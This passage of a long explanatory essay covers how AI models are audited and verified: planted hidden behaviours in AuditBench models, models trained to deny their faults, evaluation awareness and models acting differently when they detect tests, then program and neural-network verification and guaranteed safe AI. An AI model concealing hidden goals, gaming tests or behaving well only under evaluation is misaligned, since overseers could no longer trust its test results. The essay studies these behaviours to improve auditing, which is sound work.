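Researchers need experiments to test whether the coupling effect holds for learned models, meaning that evaluations that find planted faults also find faults that arise unintentionally in training. They can test this only on unintended faults that somebody has discovered in another way. But they can plant the same fault by several methods and see whether an evaluation's success depends on the method. If it does, there is less reason to expect the results to carry over to faults that nobody planted.

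### Planted faults in language models

Researchers call a model with a deliberately planted fault a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and flies that biologists study. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective without telling them what it was. The three teams that found it had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. With so few teams, differences in skill or luck could also have contributed to the result.

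Automated agents can repeat such an audit many times. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours. With so small a sample, this result is reasonably compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built a much larger set of 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including excessive flattery, inventing citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it. Because the models often confessed when asked, the researchers also trained them not to, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave four models for each behaviour.

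An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Results from an automated tester with its standard scenarios | 30.9% |
| Altered internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
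| A helper that had the model write many users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper that had the model continue many pieces of raw text | 58.0% |

Extra evidence sometimes made the agent worse. Models with the "honesty" alteration often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating these false leads. In another case, a tool that reads concepts from a model's internal activity pointed to programming competitions. The agent failed to connect this to the model's hidden behaviour, which was to write code that stored the answers to test cases.

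The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted and concealed a behaviour. Averaged over all the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but only 22.2% on those trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. Tools that used the models' internal activity raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession. A detection rate measured on one kind of planted fault therefore poorly predicts the rate even for other planted versions of the same behaviour.

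Sheshadri and colleagues note that their models may be easier to audit than models whose problems arise naturally, because narrow training leaves a recognizable trace. But planting a fault can also damage a model in ways that make the fault harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 80 published models trained to follow hidden decision rules. On a test of general conversation, these models scored 85.7% as high as the original model, and some could no longer explain an answer at all.

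Wang and colleagues retrained the 80 models by a different method, which restored much of the lost ability. They used an interpretability tool called the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activity into the words the model seems to favour at that point. The more a model's general abilities improved, the more the logit lens tended to improve at revealing its rule, and the same pattern appeared in a separate set of 19 models. These correlations do not establish that the damage hid the faults, but they suggest that auditing a damaged model can give a misleading picture of how well a tool works.

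One remedy is to blend the altered model with the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × altered weights.

At q = 1 the model has the full planted behaviour, and at q = 0 it has none. Wang and colleagues look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour while restoring the model's other abilities. Blending could also produce a series of models with weaker and weaker faults, to find the weakest fault that an evaluation can detect.

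### What a 97% pass rate means

Suppose a model reaches the 97% pass mark on a safety benchmark. The chance that it still has the kind of fault the benchmark is designed to detect depends on how common such faults are, how often faulty models fail the benchmark (its sensitivity), and how often sound models fail it.

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have the fault. If the benchmark wrongly fails 5% of the 900 sound models, 855 of them pass. If its sensitivity is 60%, it fails 60 of the faulty models and passes the other 40. The probability that a passing model is faulty is then

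40 / (40 + 855) ≈ 4.5%.

The same calculation gives very different answers for other sensitivities.

| Sensitivity | Faulty models that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a passing model is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 40 | 4.5% |
| 22% | 78 | 8.4% |
| 5% | 95 | 10% |

Before the test, the chance that the model was faulty was 10%. Passing a test with 99% sensitivity reduces that chance almost a hundredfold. At 5% sensitivity, faulty models pass as often as sound ones, so the result provides no evidence. The pass mark is 97% in every row.

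The 22% row is close to the success rate for the hardest AuditBench models, though that rate comes from an agent guessing a behaviour rather than from a pass mark. AuditBench has no fault-free models, so it cannot measure how often the agent would wrongly flag one. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones. These results are encouraging, but the sample is very small. An audit that caught only 37% of such saboteurs would still have a 5% chance of catching three out of three.

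A benchmark's sensitivity also depends on how often the fault causes misbehavior. With 1,000 independent prompts and a pass mark of 97%, a model that misbehaves on 5% of prompts will almost always fail, but one that misbehaves on 2% will pass about 99% of the time, even if the oracle catches every instance. Developers who report a single sensitivity figure should therefore state which fault it applies to and how often that fault caused misbehavior.

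### When the system responds to the test

The mutants of the short program behave the same way whether or not anyone is testing them, as most software does. But engineers can write software that behaves differently during a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

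The laboratory test could detect ordinary faults, such as a broken emission-control system, so it would have scored well for sensitivity if testers had planted faults of that kind. But it could not detect a fault that disappeared during the test, and repeating the test would only have produced more passes. Researchers noticed the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote this behaviour deliberately, but a trained model might come to depend on signs of a test without anyone intending it. Evaluation awareness is a model's use of cues that suggest, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested.

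Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a theorem about what evaluators can learn from such a model. It has three assumptions:

- Evaluators observe the model's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible models include some whose behaviour depends on cues about whether they are being evaluated.
- At least two of the possible models behave identically in all the situations evaluators observe but differently elsewhere.

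Under these assumptions, no test confined to the observed situations can tell those two models apart. Both models give every possible reply the same probability throughout the evaluation, so any set of results is as likely from one model as from the other.

The argument depends mostly on the third assumption, which is almost the same as the conclusion. This assumption could hold even if no model used cues about evaluation, as with the program that stores the right answers to its tests and is wrong everywhere else. Evaluation awareness makes the assumption more plausible and explains why collecting more data under the same conditions may not help.

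Santos-Grueiro also derives a more practical result, a limit on how much a model's behaviour can differ between evaluation and use:

largest difference in probability ≤ √(2 × I),

where I is the information that the model's observations carry about which of the two it is in, measured in natural units. Suppose that the best available cue points to the right answer 55% of the time, when a coin toss would manage 50%. Then I is about 0.005, and the probability of any kind of action can differ by at most ten percentage points. If the cue is right 90% of the time, the limit is about 86 points, which guarantees very little. The observations include the task itself, so a benchmark full of unusual questions provides strong cues even if nothing labels it as a test. This supports the approach of simulating deployment with real conversations.

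In a simulation that illustrates the theorem, an agent has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Guardrails always mark the safe route in the evaluation, but they are present only half the time in use. Santos-Grueiro compared a robust agent with one designed to take a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails, running each 100,000 times under both conditions.

| | Failures in evaluation | Failures in use |
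|---|---|---|
| Robust agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that responds to guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

A tester who applied the statistics of passed tests to the second agent would conclude that failures were extremely rare. The arithmetic would be right, but the tests were not drawn from the conditions in which the agent is used.

Santos-Grueiro then trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to produce one harmless label when its instructions described an evaluation and another when they described deployment. The model produced the right label for every unseen prompt when the instructions used the wording from training. When the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it did so in only 459 of 2,880 cases, or 15.9%. Two-thirds of its replies to the reworded instructions contained no valid label, and nearly all the rest contained the evaluation label.

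So the model had learned to respond to particular wording rather than to a general idea of being evaluated. Santos-Grueiro argues that a preference for simple solutions does not reliably prevent this behaviour, because about 1,500 examples were enough to train it. That is true when the training data explicitly reward the behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would arise without that reward.

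Stronger models do notice tests. When Igor Ivanov ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 through one set of alignment tests, the model remarked on being tested in more than four-fifths of the transcripts and almost never misbehaved. Misbehaviour reappeared when this awareness was absent, which suggests that the low rate was partly a response to the test. Anthropic likewise cautions that a model may behave differently if it recognizes an evaluation, and considers this when judging what a worrying transcript implies about deployment. It also warns against reading too much into differences between models' failure rates, because it adapted the scenarios to particular models when searching for failures.

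Santos-Grueiro concludes that evaluators need evidence from inside the model, but does not claim that current interpretability tools are good enough. Internal evidence could distinguish models that behave identically throughout an evaluation. In AuditBench, though, the most successful tools used only the models' inputs and outputs.

One of its planted behaviours was to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. An agent limited to ordinary chat rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that used the model's internal activity helped. But when another tool had the model write messages as a user, some of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to make the same claim, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Both versions had only the weaker training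 against confession.

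## What it would take to verify a learned model

When two models behave identically throughout an evaluation, more tests of the same kind cannot tell them apart. A proof from the weights might, because it does not depend on which situations the evaluators chose. Such a proof needs an exact description of the mechanism, a specification, and checkable steps showing that the mechanism meets the specification. For a trained network, the weights and the code that runs them are the exact description, but the specification and the steps are much harder to get.

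### A loop and its invariant

Most programs repeat some of their steps, and a proof has to cover every possible number of repetitions. This program finds the largest item in a list a of n integers, where n is at least 1:

```
m := a[1]
i := 1
while i < n:
    i := i + 1
    if a[i] > m then m := a[i]
```

The proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is "m is one of the first i items, and none of those items is larger than m".

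- **Before the loop**, i is 1 and m is the first item, so the invariant is true.
- **Each pass** looks at one more item. If that item is larger than m, it becomes the new m, and it is also larger than everything before it. If not, m stays the same and is at least as large as the new item. The invariant is true again in both cases.
- **At the end**, i has risen by one on each pass until it reached n. The first i items are now the whole list, so m is the largest.

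This proof covers lists of every length. If the program began with m := 0, the proof would fail at its first step, because 0 might not be in the list.

According to McCarthy's *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), Alan Turing and John von Neumann each proved a small program correct by this method long before Robert Floyd described it in general form in 1967. Finding the invariant takes most of the thought. The programming language Dafny uses automatic solvers for much of a proof, but Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) concedes that users often still have to supply invariants, which few developers know how to write. Dijkstra admitted that the length of his proof of a two-line loop infuriated him. He thought programmers should prove a common kind of loop once and then use the result as a theorem.

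### Proofs of too little

A proof is only as informative as its specification. Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher, illustrates this with sorting in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*. Suppose the specification requires the output to be a list of integers in increasing order, with the same length as the input. A program that ignores the numbers in the input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on, up to the required length, meets it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input helps, but a program could still turn [1, 0, 1] into [0, 0, 1]. The specification also has to require that each number occur equally often in both lists.

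Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that in the extreme case the specification is logically equivalent to "true". Every program meets it, and a proof checker would accept the one-step proof because it is valid.

Empty or weak specifications are a greater risk when one AI model writes the program, the specification and the proof, since the weakest specification is the easiest to prove. GenProg similarly passed its tests by deleting code. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri (2024) proposes testing the specification itself by checking that it allows known right outputs and rules out wrong ones. On about 150 Dafny specifications, this measure agreed closely with people's judgements and exposed some that were mistaken. The method is much like mutation testing, but someone still has to supply the right outputs.

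### The debate over program proofs

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), two of whom had helped introduce mutation testing the year before, argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was bound to fail. They wrote that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, retell it, reuse it and find its mistakes. According to them, nobody would do this for a program proof, because such proofs are long and dull. In their example, a programmer submits 300 lines of code and returns hours later to find the word "VERIFIED" and a 20,000-line proof.

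De Millo and colleagues also objected on logical grounds that people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so some step between them has to be informal, and no proof can cover that step. Real requirements are also enormous. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. And real programs keep changing, and De Millo and colleagues saw no reason to think a proof about one version would help with the next.

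The journal printed replies that November, in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). Leslie Lamport answered that a program without a demonstration of its correctness has the status of a conjecture. W. D. Maurer accepted the point about requirements. He said a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification is what users want. A verified program might send someone a cheque for $0.00 if its specification didn't rule that out. But he denied that every change requires a whole new proof, since the proofs of unchanged subroutines remain valid.

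Maurer also denied that program proofs are too dull to share. A colleague could not see why a certain program for sorting 100 numbers always stopped, since its position in the list, I, wandered back and forth. Maurer was a mile down the interstate when he thought of counting U, the number of pairs in the wrong order, and he rushed back to say so. With a little adjustment this gave the quantity

2U − I + 99,

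which is never negative and falls on every pass, so the program must stop. De Millo and colleagues replied that this proved their point, because sorting is short and interesting while accounting software is neither. They asked for objective evidence that proofs work better than ordinary testing.

Fetzer (1988) raised a different objection in *Program verification*, arguing that a proof can be conclusive about an algorithm, which is an abstract object, but that no deduction can guarantee what a running program will do, because it is a physical process. In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten researchers called the article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and said that verification had never aimed at absolute guarantees about hardware. Fetzer replied that Hoare and Dijkstra had claimed such guarantees in their work.

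Barwise made the most useful contribution in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, also in 1989. He wrote that a program proof is about a mathematical model of a computer and that, as in any applied mathematics, its value depends on how well the model fits. He thought models of computers fit rather well, but a system also has surroundings and users, and a proof that the whole system does its job would need models of the users' beliefs, desires and abilities.

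Later evidence supports both sides. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports more than 325 bugs, found by running huge numbers of randomly generated programs through compilers. In CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof, the tests found errors only in the unproved parts. This is the kind of evidence De Millo and colleagues had asked for. But *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three verified systems. These were in the specifications, the verification tools and the unproved code connecting each system to its surroundings.

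A short program can check a long proof, so the complaint that nobody would read the proofs is now much weaker. One of De Millo and colleagues' examples was an 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which stood for eleven years before someone found its flaw. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) recounts how Georges Gonthier produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem in 2005, in about 60,000 lines. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes a machine-checked proof of Fermat's theorem that runs to 13 million lines, which its model Claude wrote in 11 days. People still have to read the statement of the theorem and its definitions, but not the proof. Lipton's *a polemical overreach* (2019) reports that a colleague of the editor of a collection of classic papers wanted the 1979 article left out because he or she considered it a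 polemical overreach. The article's argument about informal requirements still holds, though.

### From seL4 to 123 libraries

People often say verification takes 20 person-years. That figure comes from seL4, the first operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code is correct. A kernel is the core program that controls what other programs can do. Heiser writes in *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* that about 11 of those person-years went into seL4 itself and the rest into reusable proof libraries. The kernel has 8,500 lines of code and 4,900 lines of specification, and people wrote 165,000 lines of proof by hand. Heiser also cites a finding that proof length grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved, so doubling a specification can quadruple the work. In *seL4*, Heiser calls the kernel bug-free in a strong sense, but "subject to assumptions".

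In May 2026, Yao's *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) still described verified code as too expensive for most production software. That October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

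The project started from fuzz tests, in which a small program feeds a library random data to see whether it crashes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs replace the random data with every possible input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. For each input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux.

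This is a weaker kind of theorem than seL4's, so the two projects' costs are not directly comparable. An image library could decode every picture wrongly and still exit normally, and it would then pass the libtiff scripts that checked only for exit code 0. Still, nobody would have paid experts to write 180 million lines of proof by hand, so the labour that De Millo and colleagues thought prohibitive is no longer prohibitive, at least for properties like these.

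All of these theorems are about programs that people or models wrote, and none is about Claude. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if a model writes nonsense while looking for a proof, because the checker will reject it. The checker's verdict doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. The theorem would hold even if the author were careless or dishonest, so it is no evidence that the author is careful or honest. The theorem also doesn't rule out harm that the specification leaves out. A program that provably never crashes might still send its users' files to a stranger.

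### A guaranteed range for a small network

To prove something about a network, we have to reason about its arithmetic. Consider a network with two hidden units, where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise:

h₁ = relu(x − y)

h₂ = relu(y)

output = h₁ + h₂

Suppose x can be anything from 2 to 6 and y anything from 1 to 5. The simplest verification method, interval propagation, passes these ranges through the network one operation at a time.

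1. The difference x − y is smallest at 2 − 5 = −3 and largest at 6 − 1 = 5.
2. So h₁ is between 0 and 5. Since y is positive, h₂ equals y and is between 1 and 5.
3. So the output is between 0 + 1 = 1 and 5 + 5 = 10.

A few additions have given us a guarantee about infinitely many inputs, but the output range is too wide. An output of 10 would require y to be 1 in the first unit and 5 in the second, and the method doesn't track that both units use the same y.

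We can do better by keeping the formulas. When z is between −3 and 5, relu(z) never rises above the straight line 5(z + 3)/8, so

output ≤ 5(x − y + 3)/8 + y = (5x + 3y + 15)/8 ≤ 7.5.

Since relu(z) is never less than z, the output is at least (x − y) + y = x, which is at least 2.

Splitting the inputs into two cases gives an exact answer. If x ≥ y, the output is (x − y) + y = x. If y > x, the first unit contributes 0, so the output is y.

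| Method | Guaranteed range | Can it prove that the output stays below 8? |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 to 10 | No |
| Straight-line bounds | 2 to 7.5 | Yes |
| Splitting into cases | 2 to 6 (exact) | Yes |

The last method uses Dijkstra's two-case argument again to prove that this network outputs the larger of x and y whenever y is not negative. The claim is false without that condition, because the network outputs 5 for (−3, −8), where the larger number is −3.

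Because the exact problem is NP-hard in general, practical verifiers start with bounds that are quick to compute and split the problem into cases only where those bounds are inconclusive. One such verifier, α,β-CROWN, had the highest total score in the field's annual competition, VNN-COMP, every year from 2021 to 2025. The competition's networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 units to an image classifier with more than 100 million weights.

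The difficulty of verifying a network depends on how much the input may vary as well as on the number of weights. A typical theorem about an image classifier is that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular photograph will alter its label. This covers astronomically many pictures, but all of them look like the original. Held-out tests are still needed to measure how well the classifier handles other photographs. Rounding can also invalidate a proof, which is an example of Barwise's gap between a model and the thing it models. Jia and Rinard (2021), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found pictures that fooled networks a verifier had passed, because the verifier's arithmetic did not exactly match the computer's.

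Language models are even harder to verify because attention multiplies uncertain quantities, so the bounds widen quickly from layer to layer. Swapping one word for another also can't be treated as a tiny change to a number. No published proof gives a useful guarantee about a frontier language model's open-ended answers.

### Looking for structure after training

Intervals gave a poor bound because they did not account for how the two units worked together. Dijkstra advised using a mechanism's internal structure. Interpretability researchers study that structure in trained networks, trying to work out a network's algorithm from its weights.

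Gross and colleagues measured how much such an explanation helps with a proof. They wrote 102 proof strategies for their small networks, which find the largest of several integers. For four integers, running the network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, about 99.9%. Proofs that relied on the attend-and-copy explanation needed far less computation but guaranteed a lower accuracy. A fairly detailed one still guaranteed more than 90%, while the most compressed ones guaranteed less than half. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful explanation gave a better bound.

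The main obstacle was noise. The weights never match the explanation exactly, and the small differences follow no pattern that could be summarized in a proof. A proof therefore has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction. For example, 64 errors of size 0.1 could add up to 6.4, although with random signs their total would typically be about 0.8.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) later extended the method to networks that learned a harder task, combining rearrangements of five objects. Its proof ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Other researchers' published explanations of the same kind of network gave no useful guarantee. Trying to turn an explanation into a proof is therefore a good way to find out how much it leaves out. *Modular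 addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explained a step in the pizza method that earlier accounts had treated as a black box. Each hidden unit computes the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and together the units approximate the whole area.

People already knew a short algorithm for each of these tasks. Most of what a language model does may have no short algorithm, in which case it has no short proof of this kind either.

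An explanation can help even without a proof. Random tests rarely reveal that Gross and colleagues' networks copy low numbers unreliably, but a tester who knows about the weakness can choose inputs that expose it. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, propose something between testing and proof. They treat errors as unrelated until someone finds a connection, so in the example above they would use 0.8 rather than 6.4. This gives much tighter estimates, but an unnoticed connection could make them badly wrong. A model that behaves well except on a rare cue might contain such a connection. The planted-fault audits also suggest some caution about current tools for reading a model's internal activity.

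### Specifying honesty and harmlessness

Even perfect verification tools would need a specification to check a model against. A program that finds the largest item m in a list can be specified in one line, "m is one of the items, and no item is larger", but nobody has written a specification like that for honesty.

One candidate property to verify is that every factual statement the model makes is true. This is a behavioural property, but stating it formally requires a formal account of the facts, which exists for little beyond arithmetic and the contents of a database. It is also the wrong property for verifying honesty, because a model can repeat a learned mistake without lying and can deceive someone with carefully chosen true statements.

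A better property to verify is that the model never asserts what it takes to be false. This depends on the model's internal activity, so a proof would have to identify which patterns of activity mean that the model takes something to be false. Researchers can train a small classifier to predict from a model's activity whether a statement is true, but that classifier is also a learned model judged by its score.

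Harmlessness depends on what happens after the model answers. The same paragraph about drug doses may help a nurse and endanger someone else. Developers could define a harmless output exactly, as one that a particular classifier accepts, but the classifier's mistakes would then become part of the specification. A proof that the model never produces an output the classifier rejects would be a theorem about the two networks. A model that refused every request would also meet almost any specification made up only of prohibitions, much as the program that always returned 0, 1, 2 met the weak specification for sorting.

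Some narrower requirements are easy to state exactly, such as that an agent must never make a payment without a signed approval or write outside one folder. The easiest way to guarantee these is to prove something about the ordinary software around the model, such as the program that checks for the signature. As with Melo and colleagues' filter, the guarantee then holds whatever the model does. Verified kernels such as seL4 can enforce the boundary, but they can't prevent an agent from putting a persuasive lie in an email it has permission to send.

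### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to bring effects on the world into the proof. Their framework has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a **verifier**, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or does so with a high enough probability.

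The argument for this approach begins with the limits of testing, which matter most when a system can recognize tests and a single failure could be catastrophic. Other safety-critical industries have to give quantitative arguments before they deploy a system, and AI developers could do the same, starting in narrow domains. AI systems could do most of the modelling and proving, and people could audit the results. The three parts can vary in rigor, so developers don't have to wait for perfect ones.

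The guarantee holds only if the world model is right. Suppose a proof shows that, if the model is right, the chance of disaster is below one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The overall bound is then about 1%, and a better proof would not improve it. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about a test oracle that may itself be wrong.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says he likes formal verification and wants the field to pursue a portfolio of approaches, but thinks many papers substantially over-claim. He examines three reasons people give for promoting it and finds none sufficient. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the threats people worry about most involve things nobody can model well enough, such as the effect of a new molecule on a human body. Dickson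 adds that even with the right equations, a prediction would need detailed measurements of the present that nobody can collect.

This is Fetzer's objection with better examples, and Barwise's reply still applies, because the fit of a model is a matter of degree. For a controller on a power grid, engineers already have good models, and a proof could add a lot. For a general assistant, most of the harm would come from what people believe and do after reading its answers, which is the part Barwise thought hardest to model. Supporters can answer that AI systems may soon write much better world models, but people would then have to judge whether those models were right, which a proof checker can't do. The results of 2026 greatly strengthen the case for the verifier, the part of the framework that does the proving. They are weaker evidence for the other two parts, because Fermat's Last Theorem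 and "the program never crashes" were already precise statements.

### Building the network and the proof together

Dijkstra's remedy was to develop a program and its proof together. He reported in *Structured programming* that this had worked in several very difficult tasks. He was willing to ignore all programs without a suitable structure because he believed enough good ones would remain, though he admitted that he had no experimental evidence for large programs.

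Ordinary training does nothing like this. Gradient descent is a loop whose steps are designed to reduce the loss, not to preserve a property such as "never reveals the password". A property that holds after one update may therefore fail after the next, as it did in Bakman and colleagues' deliberately fragile models.

Designers can sometimes give the training loop an invariant. Suppose a network consists only of weighted sums and relu units, and the training software resets every negative weight to zero after each update. The invariant is that no weight is negative after any pass, and it implies that the output never falls when an input rises. A bank could use this to guarantee that a higher income never lowers an applicant's credit score. But the rule also excludes some networks that already have this property. The two-unit network above has a negative weight, yet its output never falls when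 x or y rises, provided neither input is negative.

A more general method is to include the verifier's bound in the loss. Networks A and B gave identical outputs for an ordinary request p and a forbidden request q. If p and q are each between 0 and 1, interval propagation gives A an output range of 0 to 1, but it gives B, whose two routes for q cancel out, a range of −5 to 6. A loss that penalizes wide ranges therefore favours A. This training is no longer score-only, because it selects partly for how easily someone can prove things about the network.

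So far, training classifiers to be verifiable has made them much less accurate. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2024) used such a loss function in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* to train classifiers on CIFAR-10's small pictures. They proved that the classifier would still be right for about 35% of the test pictures when each pixel value could change by up to 8 steps out of 255. The same classifier labelled only about 53% of the unaltered pictures correctly. Classifiers with ordinary training get more than 95% right, but a verifier can prove almost nothing about them at that level of change.
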